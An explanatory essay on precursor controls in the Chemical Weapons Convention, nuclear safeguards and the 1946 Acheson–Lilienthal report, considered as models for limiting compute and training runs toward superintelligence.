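# Precursor controls in chemical and nuclear arms control as models for AI

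## What it means to control a weapon's precursors

Precursor control means limiting, licensing or monitoring what somebody needs to make a weapon, so that others can stop the weapon before it exists. In chemistry, a precursor is a substance that reacts to form another. Some writers on AI use the word more broadly, to include materials, processes, capabilities and bodies of knowledge. Two international systems work this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts both poison gas and the chemicals a state could use to make it, and divides the main chemicals among three lists called schedules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs safeguards, which use accounting, surveillance and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Some people who want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more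 capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, now propose to control its precursors too.

Controls start with precursors because a government that has a finished nuclear bomb can hide it and threaten to use it against anyone who tries to take it away. Other states can therefore enforce a ban only if they notice the work and respond before the bomb is finished. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to do so. It depends mainly on the state's capacity for enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or for weapons), as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A rule on precursors can give other governments longer to act by slowing the work, as a limit on enrichment plants does, or by making the first visible sign appear earlier.

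### The argument of 1946

In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants how an international body might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Their answer is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who led the committee.

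In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered, then unanimously rejected, a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. One reason was that peaceful and military work on atomic energy are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and an inspector cannot see what its owner intends to do with the plutonium later. Inspection would also require a large staff. The report cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, one type of enrichment plant, and they would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. Inspectors would also fall behind the science and be unable to search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

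They gave most weight to rivalry between nations. If every nation may run plants that it could quickly convert to making bombs, each will suspect the others, and that suspicion is a reason to start a secret programme. A treaty that outlawed only the weapon would still allow those plants, and so would increase the fear it was meant to remove.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as an offence. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and would alone carry out the "dangerous" activities. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be illegal whatever the purpose, and would be a "red light" even without evidence of misuse. The reasoning was that it is much easier to discover an operation that should not exist at all than to discover that a lawful operation is doing something unlawful.

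The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning either into a weapon. Mining qualified, even though a mine is not dangerous by itself. Work with small amounts of material did not, nor did the use of radioactive tracers in medicine. A power reactor running on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with something that makes it unsuitable for explosives, was a marginal case. The consultants classed it as safe under light supervision because other countries would have a long warning. A government that diverted the fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons and could hardly hide the attempt.

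Not all of this has lasted. The consultants saw no prospect of reproducing on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, and the United States did so in a bomb in 1952, though a fusion bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so uranium remained essential. They did write that the line between dangerous and safe "will not stay fixed". By 1952 the Soviet Union had already rejected a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, which the United States took to the United Nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports one explanation, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Governments kept their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and the IAEA inspects them. That is close to the arrangement the consultants thought hopeless, so the record of safeguards since then is also a test of their argument.

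### Four kinds of precursor, four kinds of rule

Discussions of precursors often conflate four different things. The simplest is material that is used up in making the weapon, such as uranium ore or a chemical reactant. Because each weapon consumes some, an accountant can compare what went into a plant with what came out and ask about any difference. Equipment can be reused. A centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, can start on material for a second bomb once it has finished the first. Counting centrifuges therefore helps estimate the rate of production but reveals little about the total.

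Knowledge is harder to control than materials because sharing it doesn't use it up and nobody can take it back. How much it helps a recipient depends on what else they lack. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures under the 1946 plan might save up to one year for a nation that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself in five years. Sastry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about later cases, in which information about bomb design has often not been enough for a country to get the bomb. Nuclear controls can rely on restricting physical things because having the blueprints doesn't give a person plutonium.

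Some intermediate products are dangerous in their own right. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are the chief fissile materials, which can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, and anyone who steals them no longer needs a mine, an enrichment plant or a reactor. The IAEA's measure for detection, the "significant quantity", is therefore an amount of nuclear material.

Governments can also choose whether to prohibit a precursor, cap it, license it or only monitor it. Prohibition makes it an offence simply to have the material or carry out the activity. A cap permits a set quantity, and it works only if somebody can measure that quantity and nobody can defeat the cap by splitting a large holding into many small ones. The 1946 consultants considered this risk, and called small research reactors safe partly because even the pooled fuel of many would give no practical way to make a weapon.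 A licence lets approved people go ahead on conditions, and leaves a great deal to the judgement of the officials who approve them.

Monitoring does not itself stop anyone from breaking the rules, but the other rules do little without it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal inspection process. As a result, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the Soviet Union was able to develop biological weapons in secret, and the world learned of it from defectors.

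### What makes a good point of control

If precursors had no other use, governments could simply prohibit them. But most are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and weapons uses. The more valuable the peaceful use, the greater the loss from controlling the precursor and the more people will press for exceptions. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, which the consultants considered an advantage. Enriched uranium still has a fairly narrow range of commercial uses, and Sastry and colleagues point out that capable AI models have a much wider range.

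A control must therefore be placed where it will catch weapon-makers without burdening everyone else too much. Five tests help identify such points, and the 1946 report shows how uranium did on each.

1. Necessary: no known route to the weapon avoids it. Uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield bomb material too, but only with uranium to start the process.
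2. Scarce: few places or producers supply it, and a holder can keep others from using it. Rich uranium ores occur in relatively few parts of the world.
3. Visible: outsiders can tell that somebody has it or is making it. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and drew enormous amounts of power, though the consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature".
4. Measurable: inspectors can put a number on it, and so separate harmless amounts from dangerous ones. The consultants could exempt small quantities because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material.
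5. Hard to replace: it will stay necessary as the technology changes. Had there been any prospect of getting atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, the whole problem would have been "vastly more difficult".

Whether an input is necessary depends on today's methods, but judging how hard it will be to replace requires a forecast. The consultants made their forecast for "the next decade or two" and wanted an agency to keep checking it. Sastry and colleagues use a similar list for AI, asking whether an input is detectable, excludable (a holder can shut others out), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

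Every weapons programme needs skilled people, but they are a poor target for precursor controls. No inspector can measure talent well, and citation counts are an unreliable guide to it. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government may control where scientists work and whom they meet.

### Training, weights and superintelligence

Developers make a modern AI model by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. They run vast quantities of text and other data through it while an algorithm gradually changes the values to improve the output. The final values are called the model weights. Large models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and whoever has them can run the model.

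Engineers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication, and call the total the model's training compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips linked together in large data centres. Running one copy of the finished model takes only a small fraction of that computing power.

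Testers measure what a model can do with capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks often combined with extra training to draw out abilities the model does not show at first. A rule can then take effect at a capability threshold, a chosen level of measured ability. These tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a model that fails a task may only have needed a better prompt. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model can do.

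Chips do the processing in AI, so Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Data is a closer counterpart to uranium than chips are, though unlike uranium it remains intact after processing. Algorithms correspond to technical knowledge. A trained model corresponds to the intermediate product, but anybody with access can copy it, and Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel for the release of its weights.

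All four kinds of rule already appear in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the 2025 maximum, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

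The wider call for a ban came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Institute's page lists 71,390 signatures.

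The statement does not specify the stage of AI development at which a prohibition should take effect, which raises the timing problem again. If superintelligence is as hard to control as many of its opponents fear, a ban that applied only once it existed would come too late, because nobody could enforce it. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes the same point about legal definitions. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the present course to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. He and his colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they think that step could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. Someone who expects slower progress, with plenty of warning, has less reason to stop that early.

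The full 2025 text of the *International Agreement* applies the concept of breakout time to AI, where it means the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. This is harder to estimate than nuclear breakout time, which an analyst can estimate from a state's centrifuges and its stock of uranium. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous AI system, and they set their limits low for that reason.

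## How the Chemical Weapons Convention controls precursor chemicals

The 1946 consultants could propose closing every uranium mine outside their authority's control because hardly anyone needed uranium. The same approach would not work for chemicals, because factories make pesticides, plastics, inks and medicines from substances that armies have also turned into poison gas, and some of the gases are themselves industrial products. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and now has 193 members, therefore wrote two sets of rules. The first bans holding any chemical in order to poison people. The second is much narrower and determines which chemicals and factories governments must report, and which sites inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague may visit.

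### A ban that depends on purpose

In Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Members must also destroy the chemical weapons and weapons factories they already have. The reach of these obligations depends on the broad definitions in Article II. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is "any chemical reactant which takes part at any stage" in producing a toxic chemical, by any method. This includes the ingredients of binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart until shortly before use.

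Read literally, those definitions cover much of the chemical industry. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, and many common solvents and alcohols are precursors. The drafters therefore added an exception, known as the general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. An official applying this criterion to a drum of chemicals would ask three questions.

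1. Is the substance a toxic chemical, or a precursor of one? If it is neither, the rule does not apply.
2. What does the holder want it for? The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks; military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control.
3. Do the type and the amount fit that purpose? A laboratory that tests gas masks has a use for a small quantity of nerve agent and no use for a hundred tonnes.

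A holder who fails the second or third question has a chemical weapon, even if the substance is still in an ordinary drum and the holder has no shell to put it in. A drum that would be lawful in an ink factory can be a weapon if an army bought it for a gas programme. The quantity test partly answers the 1946 consultants' objection that inspectors cannot see intentions, because an inspector can count drums and compare the number with a firm's orders.

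The list of permitted purposes is open to interpretation. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Members disagreed for years about whether using such drugs this way counted as law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. In December 2021 a majority decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count.

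The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons whether or not the chemicals in them appear on its lists. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the three schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine appears on no schedule, yet a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon. Article VI, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives members the right to make and trade toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. It obliges each government to make sure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else, and it limits routine checks to the scheduled chemicals and some other large plants. These checks must not hamper economic or technological development.

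### The three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention assigns chemicals to schedules based on how useful they would be to a weapon-maker and how much legitimate industry needs them. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have produced or used as weapons, close chemical relatives with similar properties, and precursors one step from a finished agent. These chemicals should have little or no permitted use. An example is methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), a precursor of the nerve agent sarin with no significant civilian market.

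Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and textile dyeing. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk and that industry may make in bulk. It has seventeen entries, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). One is triethanolamine, a precursor of a type of mustard agent that is also an ingredient in cosmetics and cement additives.

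The schedule numbers do not rank chemicals by deadliness. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers need large amounts of it and a stricter rule would have cost too much.

Some schedule entries name a whole family of chemicals. Where an entry allows a choice of side-chains, every possible combination counts as listed, so a short schedule can cover a very large number of compounds, including ones nobody has made. Members declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC).

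The Schedule 1 rules come close to the "red light" of 1946. The *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the same American site, limits a country to holding one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquiring one tonne in any year, and allows their use only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Exceeding a tonne is a breach whatever the motive. Because the limit applies to the whole country, a government cannot get round it by dividing its stock among laboratories.

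The same rules also limit equipment. Most production must take place in one small plant, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500, and the production lines may not run continuously. These limits would slow a government that decided to cheat there. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. Research and medical facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year, and those that make less than 100 grams need not declare it. Members have relaxed the regime once, for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that medical laboratories use in diagnosis. Both countries must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical is sent from one to the other, but they can report a medical shipment of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin on the day it is sent.

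The annual quantities that trigger a duty are much higher for the other groups.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unlisted organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site must declare above | 100 g for research or medicine; the main plant and protective facility always | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
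| Inspectors may visit above | every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Notice of a routine visit | according to risk and local agreement | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest routine visit | according to risk and local agreement | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Export to non-members | forbidden | forbidden | allowed with an end-use certificate | no specific rule |

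The last column covers chemicals that are on no list. Part IX of the Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, requires governments to report sites that synthesise large amounts of organic chemicals, except those that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. Nerve agents generally contain phosphorus, and many also contain sulfur or fluorine, while mustard gas contains sulfur. A government might convert a plant that already handles these elements in bulk, so a lower reporting threshold applies to such plants. Inspectors visit chiefly to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

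Inspectors cannot visit often. A country need accept no more than 20 inspections a year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted plants combined, or three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites, whichever is lower. A country with 100 sites would get at most eight visits a year. The ceiling of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so in a country with 1,000 sites, each would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average. A computer picks the sites at random, with some weighting for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each plant, so no owner can rule out an inspection.

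### What one factory owes

A factory that makes thiodiglycol falls under the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Because thiodiglycol is a precursor and not itself a weapon agent, the highest of the regime's three thresholds applies. The factory must declare its production above 1 tonne a year and can be inspected above 10 tonnes. In its notes for British companies, the UK government (2025) describes the declaration threshold as one-tenth of the inspection threshold.

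In a year when the factory makes 600 kg, it does not have to declare the site, and inspectors do not visit. The ban still applies, and the government must still ensure that nobody diverts the product. The firm may sell only to buyers in member countries.

If a firm makes 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year, its government must file a declaration with the OPCW by the end of the following March. The declaration covers the site's owner and location, which plant makes the chemical, the plant's capacity, its output in the past year, and what the output was for, including whether the buyers were traders or other manufacturers and which countries received exports. The government must also send a forecast for the coming year at least 60 days before that year begins. If the firm then decides on an extra production run, the government must notify the OPCW five days before it starts. The same declaration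 would be required for an ink maker that bought and used 4 tonnes, because the Schedule 2 thresholds count processing and consumption as well as production.

At 25 tonnes, the factory has all those duties and must also admit inspectors. The initial inspection takes place within a year of the first declaration. The team assesses how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, and how easily it could be converted to make or fill weapons. These findings affect how often inspectors return. Later visits come at unpredictable times, at most twice a year. The inspectors check that there is no Schedule 1 chemical on site, that output matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted any thiodiglycol. They may examine storage tanks, feed lines and waste, review records, and take samples.

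The duties do not lapse if output drops back to 600 kg the next year. The thresholds apply to any of the previous three calendar years, so a single large batch keeps the site subject to declaration and inspection for three more years.

A state could still try to avoid routine inspection by spreading production across several sites. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each site separately, so ten sites making 9 tonnes each would all escape inspection. Trade figures offer some protection. Governments report how much of each Schedule 2 chemical they imported from and exported to each country, and the OPCW can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. This works less well for a state that makes everything domestically.

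### Iraq and the Australia Group

The rules on trade with non-members are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to other members, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Members had three years to end trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, a ban that took effect in 2000. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the exporter's government must get a certificate from the buyer's government, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. In it, the buyer's government must name the end-users, state what they will do with the chemical, and promise that nobody will resell it to another country or use it for weapons. These rules also gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join the treaty.

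Export controls on precursors are older than the Convention. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the war of 1980 to 1988, and against its own Kurdish population. It bought many of the ingredients on the open market. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, supplied it with more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, and a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Such sales had attracted little attention because thiodiglycol was a routine industrial product and few governments required a licence to export it.

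After United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons were being used against Iran, several Western governments began requiring licences to export precursors. Each had its own list, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed a common list, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. This became the Australia Group, an informal arrangement without a treaty, which now includes 42 countries and the European Union. The members agree on lists of precursors and of dual-use equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and valves, and each enforces the lists through its own licensing law. Members also agree to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving essentially the same one.

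The Australia Group's list of precursors goes beyond the Convention's schedules. It includes sodium cyanide, which mining companies use to extract gold, and hydrogen fluoride, which many industries need. Adding such chemicals to the schedules would require a great many ordinary firms to file declarations. Export licensing only requires officials to check shipments that leave the country, which is a much smaller job.

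Iran and some other developing countries have long objected to the Australia Group's export controls, as India did before it joined the group in 2018. They argue that exporting countries should not restrict trade between Convention members whose plants are already open to the OPCW, and they point to the Convention's commitment not to hamper development. The group's members reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone obtain chemical weapons, and that they can hardly comply without checking their exports. The history of the 1980s supports them, at least as regards states outside the treaty. Between 1983 and 1986, British firms legally sold Syria several hundred tonnes of chemicals that had probably gone into its nerve agents, as the British government disclosed in 2014.

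The effect of the controls on Iraq is harder to judge. Iraq responded by building plants near Fallujah to make its own precursors, with equipment and help from West German companies, and it kept using gas until 1988. The controls were new and had many gaps, so this is weak evidence about how a mature system would perform. But it suggests that a determined state with money and engineers will make the precursors itself if it can't buy them, which is why the group also lists equipment.

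### Inspections on challenge

Routine inspectors go only to sites that a government has declared. For a secret factory the drafters provided the challenge inspection, in Article IX, which the American site carries under the title *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Part X of the Verification Annex has the detailed procedure. (Article X of the treaty itself is about something else, the help that members owe to a country under chemical threat.)

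Any member may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of the request, three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under most international procedures, an accused state's supporters can prevent action by blocking a decision, but here they would need a three-quarters majority to stop the inspection.

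Once the inspection team arrives, it negotiates the boundary of the site with the host while inspectors watch the exits. The host can take up to 108 hours to let them inside, and may shield equipment and documents that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The Council then considers whether the host breached the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

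No challenge inspection has ever taken place, and states have clear reasons not to request one. An accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and can expect a request in return. Four or five days may be enough to clean a small site, and a team that finds nothing will in effect have cleared the accused. Governments have preferred gentler steps in the same article, such as a formal request for an explanation, which the other side must answer within ten days.

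The Convention's main instrument against undeclared factories is the challenge inspection. No state has requested one in almost thirty years, so there is no record to judge it by. The possibility of a challenge may have deterred somebody from building a secret plant, but nobody can show whether it has. A first request would now look extraordinarily hostile.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Convention has worked very well for declared weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The last were destroyed in the United States in July 2023. The hard cases involve people who declared nothing or only part of what they had.

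The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing thirteen and injuring thousands. Japan had signed the Convention, which was not yet in force, so the attacks can help assess its design but not the work of its inspectors. The sect had built a plant intended to make about seventy tonnes of sarin, but it never worked properly, and the Tokyo attack used a few kilograms.

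The Convention bans making any amount of sarin for murder, but if it had been in force when Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin, the thresholds would have covered very little of the group's activity. Aum bought common industrial chemicals through its own companies, and only sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical have to declare it to the OPCW. A buyer has nothing to declare, however much it buys. The negotiators set the thresholds with armies in mind, since an army needs many tonnes of gas for a campaign and a terrorist group doesn't.

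The Convention works against groups such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo through the laws it requires governments to pass, and through the police. In November 1994, Japanese police found a breakdown product of sarin in soil near the sect's compound, but Japan had no law against making sarin as such until April 1995. After a newspaper reported the finding in January, the sect destroyed most of its stock but hid some DF, a precursor one step from sarin. Police were preparing a large raid for 22 March. The sect expected it and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March with sarin made from the hidden DF. The Convention's drafters addressed the danger of such precursors by putting them in the same schedule as the finished agents.

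### Syria

Syria was outside the Convention when its forces fired rockets filled with sarin into the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, killing hundreds of people. Threatened with American air strikes, it joined within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly precursors rather than finished gas. Other countries had removed the last of the declared stock by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, which is probably the best thing the Convention has done. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of it at sea, including about 580 tonnes of the sarin precursor DF. A treaty that covered only finished weapons would have left Syria most of what it needed to make sarin.

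The declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 an aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than eighty people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend, who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Most involved chlorine, which waterworks need. No schedule lists chlorine and no declaration would have revealed it, so the precursor rules offered no protection against most of these attacks. The ban by purpose did apply, and it allowed OPCW investigators to name the Syrian air force as responsible for several of them.

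Over the next decade OPCW specialists repeatedly questioned Syria about its declaration, and Syria revised it many times. By the end of 2024 the specialists had raised 26 problems and resolved seven. Even so, no government requested a challenge inspection. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member, but Syria still did not submit a full declaration.

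The situation in Syria changed with the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting former weapons sites in March 2025. The OPCW said then that more than a hundred locations might have been involved in the programme, compared with the 27 production facilities the old government had declared. Work to establish what remained was still unfinished going into 2026.

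### Novichok and chemicals not yet on a list

Soviet chemists began secretly developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. Neither disclosure led to the agents being added to the Convention's schedules. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody put a Novichok agent on a door handle in the English city of Salisbury, poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. A woman who later came into contact with the discarded container died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility.

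Although the agent was not on any schedule, it was a chemical weapon under Article II because it was a toxic chemical made in order to kill. But because it was unlisted, laboratories had no duty to declare it, inspectors had no reason to look for it, and governments that tied their own licensing to the schedules did not control it. In November 2019 the members amended the Annex on Chemicals for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. Much of the delay was diplomatic, since listing the agents meant publishing information about them, and governments had been reluctant to discuss them openly while few people knew how to make them.

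The new entries were soon out of date. When the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, the OPCW found in his samples a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed families but was not on the schedule. The following year, 45 members formally asked Russia for an explanation and did not get one that satisfied them. Some governments have tried to cover such unlisted chemicals in their own laws. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, Britain requires a licence for every Schedule 1 chemical and for those that share a chemical structure with one.

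Software that designs molecules could lead to more dangerous chemicals escaping the Convention's controls. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, presents the findings of fifteen specialists in a working group on AI, which the director-general set up under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The group reported that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be about as lethal and still fall outside the present controls. Planning software might also find ways to make known agents from precursors that are on no schedule. The group called these possible routes "blind spots" in the verification system.

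The best-known evidence for the concern that AI could help design toxic chemicals is a 2022 experiment. Researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, and the group notes that this has depended on practical skill as well as access to precursors and equipment. It expects AI and automated laboratories to reduce the need for skill. It also points out that monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment will reveal only part of the activity when customers can send instructions to a remote laboratory and never handle a chemical.

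The advisers recommend that the OPCW use the same kinds of tools to map the chemicals surrounding known agents, look for synthesis routes that avoid scheduled chemicals, and predict how an unfamiliar agent would show up on a detector. This could help member states choose which chemicals to add to the schedules next. It would also help with chemicals already listed, since there is still little public information about those added in 2020, and inspectors need to know how they behave to choose protective equipment.

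The group also wants the OPCW to compile warning signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on a chemistry platform. But the organisation has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it would have to rely on governments and on the companies that sell the software. The convention's ban covers newly designed poisons as fully as it covers mustard gas, but new molecules can fall outside its lists of chemicals. This weakens the declarations, export licences and routine inspections that depend on those lists and give officials a chance to find a weapon before anyone uses it.

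## How nuclear safeguards control fissile material and enrichment

A chemist can design a poison that no control schedule lists, but every nuclear bomb so far has needed fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nuclear controls can therefore concentrate on a few materials and the plants that make them. The IAEA inspects those plants, and most of its work is accounting for nuclear material.

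### Why fissile material is the hard step

The United States spent more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent. Its scientists were so confident of the uranium design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, that they did not test a complete bomb of that type before the attack on Hiroshima.

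Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Ordinary chemical processes cannot separate the two because they are the same element, so enrichment plants exploit a difference in weight of about 1 per cent. Most plants spin uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges so that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. A single centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

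Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate it, but they must dissolve highly radioactive spent fuel behind thick shielding, a process called reprocessing. Both producing plutonium and enriching uranium take specialised plants and usually years of work. Once a state has the material, the remaining work (casting metal, shaping explosives, testing the electronics) can be done in workshops that look like many others.

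Enriching uranium, the hard step in making a uranium bomb, has become easier to hide since 1946. A centrifuge plant is far smaller than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and uses a small fraction of the power. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

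The NPT requires a non-nuclear state to declare its nuclear material and keep it in peaceful use. It does not forbid the state to enrich uranium, at any level, or to separate plutonium. It also does not cap how much of either the state may hold, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention limits each state to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all have enrichment plants, and Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

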